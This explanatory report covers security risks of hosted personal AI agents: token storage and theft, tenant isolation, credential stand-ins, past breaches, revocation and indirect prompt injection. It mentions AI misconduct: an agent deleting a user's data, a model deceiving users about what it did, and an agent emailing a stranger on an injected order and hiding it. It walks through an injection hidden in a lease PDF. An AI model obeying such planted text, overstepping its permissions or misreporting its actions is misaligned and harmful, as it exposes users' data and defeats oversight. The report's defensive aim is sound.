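# Security risks of hosted personal AI agents with access to email, documents and social accounts

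## What a hosted personal agent is and who might attack it

A hosted personal agent is an AI system that runs on a company's servers and acts for one user through that user's email, documents, web browser and social accounts. Google, Meta and OpenAI each launched one for the general public in 2026, called Gemini Spark, Muse and dots respectively. A chatbot can help word an email, while an agent can, at least in theory, read a coworker's message, decide on a reply and send it (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*).

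To let the agent act, the user gives it lasting permission to read a mailbox, post to an account or spend money. The permission stays in force while the user is asleep, and anyone who manages to steer the agent can use it too.

The provider is the company that runs the service. Its users are called tenants, the cloud computing term for customers who share the same machines, and the service is called multi-tenant. An attacker can usually become a tenant as easily as anyone else.

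These products grew out of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. OpenClaw is self-hosted: people install it on a computer of their own and connect their accounts to it themselves. Gizmodo credited it with starting the craze for personal agents, which large companies then joined with closed products of their own. Hosting spares the user the installation and lets the agent work with the laptop shut. It also moves the agent's working files, and the credentials for the user's accounts, onto the provider's machines. (Self-hosting has its own risks, since each user then has to secure the computer.)

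### One request from start to finish

Suppose a woman who rents a flat asks her agent to answer her landlord's email about the new lease. We call her "the renter" because we reserve "tenant" for its technical sense.

Her message goes first to the harness, the ordinary software around the AI model. The harness assembles the model's input, runs any operations the model's output calls for, and feeds the results back in. The model is a large language model, which turns text or images into more text. It cannot open a mailbox itself, but it can produce a tool call, a short structured request such as "search the mail for messages from this address", for the harness to run. In Gemini Spark, the model is Gemini 3.5 and the harness is a Google system named Antigravity, according to The Next Web's *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague* (2026).

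For the first run of the model, the harness combines the renter's message with the provider's standing instructions, a list of available tools and some notes from memory, a store of facts that the agent keeps between conversations. In its launch announcement for Muse, Meta gave the example of an agent that recalls friends' dietary restrictions before it sends dinner invitations. A dot starts with whatever ChatGPT has already remembered about its user, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

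The model's first output is a call to search the mailbox. The harness passes it to a connector, the software that links the agent to an outside service, in this case Gmail. Gmail requires an OAuth token as proof of permission. The token is a credential that lets software use an account without its password, within stated permissions. The renter created it weeks earlier, when she connected her account and approved a list of requested permissions. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* advises users to review that list before approving it, which is sound advice because the list sets the outer limit of what the agent can do. Each permission on the list is called a scope. One scope may cover reading mail and another sending it, and Muse's users choose between the two. The provider keeps the token in a protected database called a token store, and the connector sends it to Gmail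 with every request.

Gmail returns the thread, and the harness adds it to the model's input. The landlord's last message has the draft lease attached as a PDF. On the next tool call, the harness saves the PDF to the agent's own computer, extracts the text and adds that to the input as well.

The agent's "own computer" is usually a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer with its own operating system. Software called a hypervisor divides one physical machine's hardware among several VMs. Containers also keep programs apart, but all the containers on a machine share one operating-system kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and devices. A single flaw in that kernel can therefore expose every container on the machine, whereas an intruder in a VM still has to get past the hypervisor. Containers start faster and cost less than VMs, so cloud companies use both.

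The three services use VMs differently. Muse's VM belongs to one user and holds the agent and that user's data and credentials. In *OpenAI's Dots*, Voorhees (2026) reports that the dot he set up had a virtual Linux computer. The business version of Gemini Spark gives each task a temporary VM that disappears afterwards, according to Duke University (2026). A temporary VM leaves less for an intruder to return to, but the agent's memory and the connected accounts remain after it is gone.

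The lease mentions the city's cap on yearly rent increases, so the agent looks up the cap. A browser inside the VM loads the city's page, and the page's text, or a screenshot of it, is added to the model's input. This page is public. If it required a login, the browser would sign in with a saved password and then hold a session cookie, a small piece of data that lets a website recognise a visitor who has already signed in. A cookie does much the same job as a token but seldom has scopes, so whoever holds it can do nearly everything on that site that the user can.

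The model now has the thread, the lease and the city's rule, and it writes a reply and a call to send it. Because sending has consequences outside the service, providers put an action check at this point. An action check is a process outside the agent's model that allows a proposed action, blocks it or refers it to the user. In Muse, the check is a separate agent named Sentinel. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a dot acts. The renter reads the draft and approves it. The connector then presents the token again, this time using the scope for sending, and Gmail delivers the reply under her name. The harness may save a note to memory, for example that the lease ends in March.

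By the end, the model's input contains text from the renter, the provider, the landlord and the city in one sequence, although the landlord and the city have no right to give the agent orders. The token, the cookies, the memory and (in Muse and dots) the machine all remain after the reply is sent.

When Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer used a dot to help with an insurance broker's document in September 2026, it found his lease, researched city websites and checked budget documents, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

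### The services in late 2026

Google was the first of the three. Android Authority reported that the company announced Gemini Spark at its I/O developer conference on 19 May 2026 and gave it to trusted testers that week, with US subscribers to its AI Ultra plan to follow. According to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026), the company was extending Spark by 14 July to Ultra subscribers wherever its Gemini apps operate, except in the European Economic Area (EEA), Nigeria, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Two days later it began the rollout to AI Pro subscribers in the US. Google's *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026) announced a rollout to Pro subscribers in Australia at the end of the month.

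Spark needs no setup to reach Gmail, Docs and Sheets, since Google runs those services too. Over the summer Google connected Spark to its note and task apps, then to outside services including Dropbox, Canva, Instacart and OpenTable. It also let Spark edit documents that a user shares with other people.

Meta launched Muse, a service for people aged 18 and over, on 8 September 2026. *Meta tackles the launch of agentic AI with Muse* (Schenck, 2026) reported that iOS and Android users in the US could sign up from the start. *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU* (Faisal, 2026) reported that it reached the UK in late November, and Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the EU launch on 7 December. Most people use Muse for free. Heavier users can subscribe for $20 or $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent*. Muse runs on Meta's Muse Spark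 model, which is unrelated to Google's Spark.

Muse connects to a wide range of apps, including email, calendar, financial, health and fitness, and smart-home apps, according to SiliconANGLE. Users can talk to it through WhatsApp, and it can work from recipe videos they saved on Instagram and pay for purchases through Link, Stripe's payment wallet. Voorhees notes that it can also join a Tailscale network, a private network that links a user's own devices, so for some users it may also be able to reach computers at home.

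Muse also has the clearest user numbers. Around the start of October, more than 3 million people prompted it at least once a week and more than 4 million used it in some way, according to internal data in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts. That total can include people who don't use the agent every week, so the figures do not show that use tripled in three weeks. The larger number still matters for security because an idle account can hold live tokens.

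OpenAI introduced dots on 29 September 2026 at DevDay, its developer conference. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls them "always-on agents". At first, personal accounts could get them only with ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month. On 2 December OpenAI extended them to the $20 Plus plan and to users in the EEA, the UK and Switzerland. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* adds that they are on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations.

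A new dot has its virtual computer but no access to the user's other tools, and it asks for permission as tasks require it. The tools it can request depend on what the user has connected to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Connect your favorite business tools to ChatGPT* lists Gmail, Google Drive, Outlook, Teams, Slack and GitHub among the options, and its *ChatGPT release notes* say that Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar were added on 27 October. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that, with permission, a dot can also fill in website logins from a password manager and, in the US, check out with ChatGPT Wallet once the user approves the purchase. A user can also give it a Mac to work on.

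The model behind a service can change while the product keeps its name. Dots launched on GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI began routing tasks among different models to save computing power. A test of how well one model resists attack may therefore not apply to the service a particular user gets.

The agents are also getting more ways to communicate. Spark can already take tasks at a dedicated Gmail address, and Keverenge reports that dots will soon have email addresses too, so that a user can copy a dot in on a scheduling thread. An address also lets people other than the user write to the agent directly. How much this adds to the risk will depend on whose mail the agent accepts.

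### Five sources of harm

Harm to a user can come from an outsider who sends content, another tenant, a malicious add-on or connected service, the provider or its staff, or the agent's own error. These sources begin with very different levels of access.

The outsider starts with the least access, having no account on the service, no token and no code on the provider's machines. To place text in the model's input, the outsider needs only the renter's email address or a web page that her agent is likely to visit. If that text contains hidden instructions and the agent follows them as if the renter had given them, the attack is an indirect prompt injection, and the outsider can use whatever permissions she granted the agent. The usual aim is exfiltration, which means moving the victim's data to a place the attacker can read. In the landlord example, the outsider could be the landlord, someone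 who has broken into the landlord's mailbox, or whoever wrote the lease template.

Another tenant starts inside the service, with an account, an agent and a VM like the renter's. None of these gives access to her data if the provider's separation works. But her VM may run on the same physical machine as the attacker's, and the two agents are likely to share other parts of the service, such as the servers that run the model. A hostile tenant can look for flaws in anything they share. Breaking out of a VM into the host computer or other users' machines is called a VM escape. Meta says that no one else's agent can reach a user's Muse, a promise that depends on this kind of separation. A hostile tenant can also attack by sending the renter an email, as an outsider would.

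A malicious add-on gets its access from the user, who connects it to the agent. Other companies or individuals write these connectors, often using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI models to tools. The add-on's operator receives whatever the agent sends it during a task. Whatever the add-on returns goes into the model's input, as does the description of itself that it gives the harness. It can therefore both collect data and plant instructions without breaking into any system. An add-on can also become malicious after the user connects it, if the service changes owners or an intruder takes it over.

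Providers differ in how freely they let users add custom apps. Since 29 June 2026, Gemini Spark users have been able to add one by entering the web address of its MCP server. In ChatGPT's business and enterprise workspaces, only owners and administrators can add one, and each user must then link an account separately. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* says this restriction is meant to stop ordinary users from accidentally adding unvetted integrations, and it tells administrators to watch for prompt injection. The restriction helps an employee more than it helps the renter, who has no administrator.

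The provider already has access, because it runs the physical machines, the harness and the token store, and can change the software on all of them. Unless special hardware prevents it, an employee with enough privileges, or an intruder who takes over that employee's account, could read a user's files or use their tokens. The provider can also use data in ways its terms of service permit. Axios reported that Meta can use people's queries to its models by default, though users can turn this off. Meta says it keeps conversations and VM data away from its advertising systems. At launch, Meta also announced a Confidential VM for later in 2026. A confidential VM uses hardware to protect its memory, which is meant to stop the provider from reading it. In Meta's version, only the user would hold the encryption key.

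The last source is the agent itself, with no attacker involved. An agent can misread a request, pick the wrong recipient or delete the wrong thing, all with every permission the user has granted. Summer Yue, who works at Meta, has said publicly that an OpenClaw agent deleted some of her data after she gave it access to her email. An agent can also give a false account of its work. The day before it launched dots, OpenAI announced that it had scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. To its credit, OpenAI did not put that model into dots, but the episode suggests that users should not rely on an agent's own report to find out what went wrong. Muse's audit trail of past and planned actions can help here if it does not depend on the agent's own description of events.

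Limiting what the agent may do reduces the damage from an outsider's prompt injection or an honest mistake, but does not protect against a staff member who reads the token store. Strong isolation between VMs stops attacks from other customers on the same host, but not attacks that arrive by email. A provider can therefore correctly call one part of its service secure while the user remains exposed through another.

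### Why open sign-up matters

The hard part of attacking a company's servers is usually getting code to run on them. Attackers have to trick an employee, steal a password or find a flaw in a system exposed to the internet. A hosted agent service removes that step. An attacker signs up, receives a VM and asks the agent to write and run a program on it. This is a normal use of the product, and OpenAI itself suggests that users have a dot write and test code. At this point the attacker has not bypassed any security barrier and may not have broken any rule.

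Webmail and cloud computing also have open sign-up, but cloud computing is the closer comparison because its customers can run their own programs on the provider's machines, which a Gmail user cannot do on Google's mail servers. Companies such as Amazon have rented VMs to strangers for two decades, and hypervisors have had to withstand hostile customers throughout that time. The providers of personal agents can draw on that experience, so open sign-up alone is no reason to think that one user can easily reach another's VM. However, a neighbouring VM in Muse holds another person's data and the credentials for that person's connected services, whereas a rented cloud server may hold nothing of value to a thief.

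Signing up also lets attackers study the service from inside their own VM. They can examine the operating system, see which network addresses respond, test what the action check lets through and rehearse an email attack on their own agent before sending it to anyone else's. If the provider closes their account, they can try to open another, and Muse's basic account is free. A dot costs $20 and requires a payment card, which is a small obstacle but unlikely to deter someone who is after bank logins or company mail.

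The provider can defend against hostile tenants by limiting how many accounts one person opens, watching for VMs that behave oddly and cutting a machine off within seconds. Sentinel, the action check, may also restrain them. Meta says that nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. If that holds for every program in the VM, an attacker's code would need the same approval. But Sentinel runs on the same VM as Muse, kept apart at the system level, so a tenant who gains full control of the VM may be able to get around it.

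## How access to a user's accounts is granted, stored and stolen

To read another user's mail, an attacker with a VM on the agent service still needs either the credential for that mailbox or control of an agent that has it. The credential is an OAuth token if the outside service offers one, and otherwise a session cookie or a password.

### An OAuth grant, step by step

When the renter connects Gmail to an agent such as Muse or a dot, the provider's app sends her browser to a Google page. The request includes the provider's registered ID, the scopes the provider is requesting and the address to return her to. She signs in there, on Google's page, so the provider never handles her password. Google then shows her a consent screen that names the provider and lists the scopes.

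If she approves, Google sends her browser back to the provider with an authorization code. The code shows that she consented but does not itself give access to the mailbox. It works only once, and the OAuth standard recommends that it expire within ten minutes. The provider's server sends the code directly to Google, along with a secret that Google issued when the provider registered.

OpenAI's app security whitepaper says that ChatGPT's connections follow OAuth 2.1, which adds a safeguard called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The provider generates a random value and first sends Google only a scrambled version. It must later send the original with the authorization code, so someone who copies the code from the user's browser cannot redeem it.

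Google issues an access token and a refresh token in return for the code. The access token gives access to the mailbox within the approved scopes and usually expires after about an hour. Gmail accepts it from anyone who presents it. The refresh token obtains new access tokens, so the user does not have to approve the connection again every hour. A refresh token normally has no expiry date, but it stops working if it goes unused for six months.

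Using two tokens limits the damage from some thefts. The provider sends the access token with every request, so it has more chances to leak, but it soon expires. The provider sends the refresh token only to Google's token server and must include its own secret. A thief who copies refresh tokens from a database but not the secret normally cannot use them, but an intruder on the servers that refresh access tokens can probably find the secret as well.

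OpenAI encrypts the refresh tokens it stores, which it must keep for as long as the connection lasts. It creates an access token when a request needs one and, apart from brief caching, discards it almost immediately afterwards, so a thief has little time to steal it from memory. For businesses that want ChatGPT to index a whole workspace, OpenAI also holds an administrator's credential, which can reach far more than one employee's files.

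### What a thief could do with each Gmail scope

| Gmail scope | What a thief could do | What the thief still could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Copy every message and attachment, and read password-reset links and sign-in codes as they arrive | Send mail, or delete the messages that might alert the user |
| Send | Write to the user's landlord, bank or employer from the user's own address | Read the mailbox, including replies that arrive there |
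| Full access | Do all of the above, and permanently delete messages to hide it | Change the password of the Google account itself |

Google also has a scope between these that allows reading, sending and moving messages to the trash, but not permanently deleting them. Google classes the read and full scopes as "restricted", a stricter category than it uses for the send-only scope. An outside company that keeps restricted data on its servers must pass a security assessment. This ranking makes sense because a thief who can only send must already know whom to write to and what to say.

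A token's scope, or what it permits, is separate from the settings in the agent's app. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT's permission settings control how it uses access it already has, and do not change what the outside service granted. A user can therefore tell ChatGPT to ask before every email while the stored token still permits sending without approval. Someone who steals the token does not go through ChatGPT, so the setting does not stop them. Muse lets the user choose between reading and sending, but choosing reading alone limits what a thief can do only if Meta then requests a narrower token.

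### Why a mailbox opens other accounts

Giving an agent read access to email is cautious if the agent is honest, but a thief who steals the access token can use it to take over the user's accounts on other sites. Most websites let people who have forgotten their password request a reset link by email. The thief can enter the user's address on a shopping site, request a reset, open the link from the user's mailbox and choose a new password. Some sites also email a short code at sign-in as a second check, and the thief can read that too.

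OpenAI warns that someone who has taken over a user's email or phone number may use it to recover the user's ChatGPT account. The thief could then reach every account the user has connected to ChatGPT. OpenAI's optional Advanced Account Security setting prevents this by turning off recovery by email and text message. Users instead recover the account with a security key, a recovery key or a backup passkey (a cryptographic key, usually kept on a phone or computer, that replaces the password). OpenAI's support staff cannot help someone who loses all of these.

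A thief with access to a user's email can't break into every account by resetting its password. Some sites still require a passkey or an authenticator app after the reset, and banks often ask for more than an emailed link. A thief with read access alone also can't delete the reset message, so the user may see it. Even so, connecting a mailbox to an agent partly connects the accounts that rely on it for recovery.

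### Accounts that have no narrow scopes

For many accounts, an outside agent can't get a suitable token. X has separate scopes for reading posts, writing posts and reading direct messages, but Instagram offers scopes only for business and creator accounts. In December 2024 it shut down the interface that had given outside apps limited access to personal accounts. Meta can build its own connector, and *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) lists Instagram and Facebook among Muse's first connectors. Another company's agent would have to use a personal Instagram account through a browser, signed in as the user.

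On 25 August 2026, OpenAI enabled the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT that carries out longer tasks, to sign in to websites. Until shortly before then, OpenAI's documentation had said that the browser would not accept any credentials, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in*. Dots could also sign in to websites from 2 December.

OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes how a user signs in to a website. When the browser reaches a login page, the task pauses and a separate review model checks the request and the destination for signs of phishing. The user then sees a secure form, can inspect the website's address, and types the username, the password and any security code. These go to the remote browser without passing through the model, and OpenAI does not store the username or password.

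The browser keeps the session cookie so that later tasks can use the account without another login. In *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* (Voorhees, 2026), a reviewer signed in to two sites from an iPhone and could then use both sessions from his Mac. This shows that the login is tied to the user's ChatGPT account rather than to the device where the user typed the password. Anyone who gets into the ChatGPT account may be able to use those sessions.

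Notebookcheck argues that the session cookie matters more than the password, because it can open an account without the password or the second factor. This is mostly right, but some sites tie a session to one device or ask for the password again when the user connects from a new location, and many ask for it again before changing the account's email address.

OpenAI limits what the agent can do in these sessions. By default, the cloud browser asks for the user's approval before it opens a new site, and that approval does not cover purchases there. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the user must take over from dots to finish some tasks, including changing a password and transferring money. These limits apply to the agent, so they do not restrict a thief who copies the cookie to another browser, as with Gmail.

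### Keeping the credential away from the model

The easiest way to let an agent use a secret is to put it in a file the agent can read, and self-hosted agents have often worked this way. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) studied 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues about the security of OpenClaw. One report described local configuration files that could contain passwords and API keys, which are credentials that let one program use another. The researchers used it to reconstruct how secrets could leak without an attacker. A user asks the agent to debug a project, the agent opens the likely configuration files, and the secrets enter the model's input and perhaps its answer. The posts and issues are users' and developers' accounts, and the researchers did not confirm that each weakness was exploitable, but this one needs little proof because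 text in a model's input can end up in its output.

A safer design gives the model a placeholder, a string that refers to the credential but does not contain it in usable form. The model, or a tool it calls, prepares a request with the placeholder where the password or token should go. A separate process at the network boundary replaces the placeholder with the real credential and sends the request on, and the reply comes back without the credential.

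OpenClaw has since adopted a version of this for some credentials. Its stand-in is an encrypted value, which appears in logs and error messages in place of the key. For credentials the agent uses in its own environment, an optional proxy replaces the stand-in with the key only when the request is going to the host assigned to that credential. An attacker who tricks the agent into sending the stand-in to another server gets a string that is useless there.

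Muse builds the separation into each user's VM, which Sheasha describes as "two isolated security domains on one box". The harness, the user's working files and the programs Muse runs are all in a container, while the credential service runs outside it on the same VM. A program with the highest privileges inside the container has only ordinary privileges outside it, and the harness never receives the real credentials. Meta chose this design assuming that the agent may be under attack, because Muse handles strangers' emails and web pages inside the container.

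Muse handles payment cards similarly. Stripe's Link gives the agent a single-use card number for each purchase, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its 'secure by design' personal AI agent Muse* (2026). This stand-in is stronger than the others in one respect, because the shop never gets the real number either.

Dots can log in to websites with passwords from a connected 1Password vault. The dot requests a login, the user picks and approves it, and 1Password fills in the form. Once the website accepts the login, 1Password removes the credential from the page so that the dot cannot read it later in the task. Connecting the dot does not give it access to the rest of the vault.

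A password hidden from the model may still pass through the provider's computers. OpenAI's secure form sends the password to a browser on OpenAI's own computer, which has to handle it at least briefly. The version of 1Password for Anthropic's Claude works through a desktop app and a browser extension, and 1Password says the password never passes through the agent provider's infrastructure, which protects it from the provider too. This is harder to arrange when the browser runs in the provider's cloud.

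Stand-ins for a secret also fail to protect it if the secret reaches the agent another way. Xcelcor points out that OpenAI's protections don't cover a password that the user pastes into the chat or saves in a document. OpenClaw's documentation warns that a permitted service can return a credential to the agent in its reply.

### The confused deputy

Hiding the token prevents its theft, but an attacker can still deceive the agent into using it. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy. His example was a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected system folder so it could record usage statistics there. A user told it to save output under the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder. The user could not write to that file, but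 the compiler could, so it overwrote the billing records.

In the renter's case, someone sends her an email with a hidden instruction for her agent to forward her bank statements (an indirect prompt injection). The model produces a call to send them. Because Gmail is an approved destination, the credential service attaches the real token to the request. Gmail accepts the token and delivers the message, so the statements are stolen even though the token never leaves the provider's control.

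No component that handles the credential can tell whose wishes a request reflects. The token shows that the renter authorised the agent, but not that she wanted this email sent. Companies that sell or build these protections acknowledge this limit. 1Password tells customers that an agent may see information and take actions once it is signed in, and OpenClaw says that its stand-ins do not prevent misuse of an authorised service.

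Stand-ins are still worth having because someone who steals a real token can use it from any computer, at any speed, while it remains valid. Someone who fools the agent is limited to the agent's tools and any checks the provider applies to its actions. Their requests may also leave a record, and pausing the agent stops them. Narrow scopes help against both attacks. Neither a thief nor a fooled agent can send email through Gmail with a read-only token, though the agent may have other ways to send data out.

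### Two bulk losses

A thief who breaks into a provider's token store can gain access to thousands of accounts at once, which is faster than stealing from one user at a time. The closest precedent is the theft from Drift, an AI chat agent owned by the software company Salesloft. Businesses put Drift on their websites to talk to potential customers and connected it to their records in Salesforce, a customer database service. Some also connected it to their email.

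Google's threat intelligence team reported on 26 August 2025 that an intruder had used OAuth tokens from Salesloft's Drift to export data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts, from 8 August until at least 18 August. A Google analyst said more than 700 organisations may have been affected. Salesloft later published the security firm Mandiant's finding that the intruder had been in Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept its code, between March and June. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens.

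The stolen tokens came from logins that users had already completed, so two-factor authentication, which protects the login, did not help. The customers had not fallen for a phishing email or chosen a weak password. The intruder searched the exported records for more credentials, including Amazon cloud keys and access tokens for the data company Snowflake. Cloudflare, one of the affected customers, found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all. A personal mailbox may well contain similar credentials.

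Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the exports began. Google later found that the intruder had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Google revoked those tokens, and on 28 August it advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline in early September.

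A hosted agent provider that keeps its users' tokens together runs the same kind of risk. Muse should make bulk theft harder because it keeps each user's credentials in that user's VM, so copying one database would not yield them all. But an intruder with staff privileges remains a threat, because Meta can technically look inside the VMs. Meta's David Singleton has admitted this, according to SiliconANGLE, although the company's policies forbid it.

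The second case, Moltbook, involved more tokens, but each was much less useful to an attacker. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, many of them OpenClaw agents, that became popular in late January 2026. Researchers at the security company Wiz found a database key in the code the site sent to every visitor's browser. This type of key is meant to be public, provided the database has rules about which rows a visitor may read or change. Moltbook had not set those rules, so anyone with the key could read and alter the whole database.

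Wiz reported that the database exposed 1.5 million API tokens belonging to agents, about 35,000 email addresses and private messages between agents. Some of the messages contained OpenAI API keys in plain text. Only about 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents. A Moltbook token let its holder post as the agent on Moltbook but did not give access to the owner's Gmail, as a token stored by a personal agent might. The OpenAI keys were more serious because anyone who had them could use them outside Moltbook and run up charges.

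Wiz contacted Moltbook's maintainer on 31 January. The repair took about three hours and several attempts. The first fixes stopped outsiders from reading the main tables, but Wiz then found that outsiders could still change posts, and later that more tables were open. An outsider who can edit posts can put instructions in front of every agent that reads them, so write access may have been the greater danger. Wiz's discovery is not evidence that criminals had also found the hole, but any tokens copied before the repair would stay valid until the service replaced them.

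### Revoking access

If the renter learns that her agent's provider has lost tokens, she should first remove the agent from the list of third-party connections in her Google Account. This cancels the grant and disables any stolen copy of the refresh token. She should then disconnect Gmail in the agent's app so that the provider deletes what it has stored. OpenAI says that switching an app off typically triggers both revocation and deletion, but she can confirm that the connection is gone only by checking Google's list.

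Changing the password does not always end an agent's access to an account. According to Google's developer documentation, a password change revokes refresh tokens that include Gmail scopes, but not those that cover only Drive or Calendar. For work accounts, according to Microsoft's documentation, tokens held by apps running on a company's servers, the kind a hosted agent would use, remain valid after a password change until someone revokes them. On some services, an access token keeps working until it expires, even after the refresh token has been revoked.

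Some websites cancel all session cookies when the password changes, while others leave existing sessions open. According to OpenAI, clearing a site's data in ChatGPT's cloud browser signs the agent out. This removes the agent's copy of the cookie, but whether another copy still works depends on the website. If the site has a button to sign out of all devices, the user should use that as well. Disconnecting 1Password stops the agent from using it for new logins but doesn't end existing sessions. The user should also change any password she has pasted into the chat.

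Revoking access cannot take back what a thief has already read, and it may not delete the provider's own copies. When a business lets ChatGPT index its files, OpenAI stores text extracted from them as well as the search index. Administrators have a separate control to purge the index after they revoke the credentials.

If a thief may have had access to a user's email, the user has to secure the mailbox first, because until then the thief can use it to reset any new password the user sets elsewhere. The next accounts to secure are the agent's own account and any that sent reset links or sign-in codes to the mailbox while the thief could read it.

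## How text in emails, documents and web pages can take over the agent

An attacker who cannot steal the renter's tokens can still try an indirect prompt injection, which works because the model cannot reliably tell a stranger's words from the renter's.

### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words turned into numbers. It receives all its input, from the renter's request to the lease, as one sequence of tokens. The harness marks each part of the sequence with a role tag, which is also made of tokens. The system tag marks the provider's instructions, the user tag marks the renter's request, and the tool tag marks whatever a connector or the browser returned. Providers train their models to rank system text above user text and to treat tool text only as information.

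Nothing in the sequence enforces this ranking. A computer's processor can block anything in memory marked as data from running, whatever it contains, but a language model has no equivalent mechanism. It computes each new token from all the earlier ones, both tags and text, and training only makes it more likely to follow the tags.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that wording outweighed role tags in how four open models internally represented text. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell, from a model's internal activity, which tag a passage carried. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. When they then applied it to real user messages wrapped in the tool tag, it still gave these messages an average 76–88% probability of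 being user text, and at most 20% of being tool text.

This affects whether an agent obeys an inserted order. The researchers put the same order, to upload a secret file, in 212 different contexts, some of which just stated that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when the order registered least strongly as user text and 70% when it registered most strongly. The four models tested have 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the larger models behind commercial agents may tell the roles apart better.

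A model can resist an injected order because it identifies the order as coming from a web page, or because the order resembles attacks from its training. The second kind of resistance fails when an attacker finds new wording, and Ye and colleagues argue that current models mostly rely on it. Attackers can also imitate the tags that mark where text came from. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes how fake role markers placed in outside content can lead an agent to treat the text that follows as a legitimate instruction.

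### An instruction inside the lease

Suppose an attacker breaks into the landlord's mailbox and sends the renter a draft lease. In tiny white type, the attacker has added a paragraph of instructions for any assistant handling the document to attach the renter's last three bank statements to the reply.

The renter opens the PDF and sees an ordinary lease. When the harness extracts the text, it discards colour and font size, so the extra paragraph looks like any other clause in the model's input. The model then requests a search of the mailbox for bank statements. The harness runs it, since it had just run a similar search for the landlord's thread. The harness adds the three statements it finds to the model's input, and the model drafts a reply with all of them attached.

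So far nothing has left the renter's accounts. If the agent needs her approval to send the reply, she can still notice the attachments, although they may be easy to miss if the reply answers the landlord well. If the agent can send without her approval, she may never find out. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent who else is coming to a networking event. The agent looks up the guests, follows an injected instruction to email a stranger, and gives the user only the guest list. Another agent, running on Llama 3.3 70B, also sends the email but tells the user about it.

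In the lease example, the agent failed to keep the renter's request separate from the document it was about. Only tags and the model's training separate the two.

### Six routes into the model's input

| Route | Who can write to it | What sets it off | Would the user see the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email body | Anyone with the user's address | The agent reads the inbox | Not if the sender hides it in the formatting |
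| Attachment | The sender, or whoever wrote the file | The agent opens the file during a task | Not if it is in white or tiny type |
| Calendar invitation | Anyone with the user's address, unless the user restricts invitations | The agent lists upcoming events | Yes, if the user looks at that event |
| Shared document | Anyone who can edit it or share it with the user | The agent uses the document | Only on opening it, and easily missed in a long one |
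| Web page | The site's owner, an intruder, or anyone who can post there | The agent visits the page | Rarely, because the agent does the reading |
| Social message or comment | Anyone the platform allows to write there | The agent reads the thread, or someone addresses it | Usually, but perhaps only after the agent has acted |

None of these routes requires the user to click a link, and the malicious email can be one the user never asked about. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026) describes an agent that searches an inbox for a friend's recommendation so it can book a place to stay. Any message that turns up in the search could make the agent book somewhere else or forward the inbox. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes an office assistant that starts work whenever an email or invitation arrives, without waiting for the user to ask.

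Criminals have begun to write phishing emails aimed at AI agents. Arntz (2026), in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant*, warned of such emails on 12 October. Ten days later, the company Sublime Security observed a wave of fake invoices for around $88,000, according to Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*. The financial controllers who received them saw a forged email thread and an expiring discount, as in an ordinary fraud. The emails also contained an instruction for AI agents, hidden in white one-pixel type and in special characters that do not display. This shows that attackers think the method is worth trying, but it is weaker evidence of the risk than a successful theft would be.

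Unlike an attachment, a shared document can be changed by a collaborator after the user has read and trusted it. The risk also depends on what the user asks for. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) hid instructions in a to-do list and had the user ask the agent to complete the items in order. This user had asked the agent to follow the list's instructions, whereas someone who asks for a summary of a file wants none of its instructions followed. The attack worked between never and half the time, depending on the model.

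An attacker who puts instructions for agents on a public web page can affect people they have never heard of. For example, a fraudulent restaurant listing on Google Maps with an instruction in its name could reach anyone who asks an assistant where to eat nearby. *The Inbox Is the New Attack Surface*, a blog post by copilot-autogent, cites the Cloud Security Alliance in reporting that Google found 32% more malicious content of this kind on the web in February 2026 than in November 2025. That increase does not measure how likely an agent is to encounter such a page.

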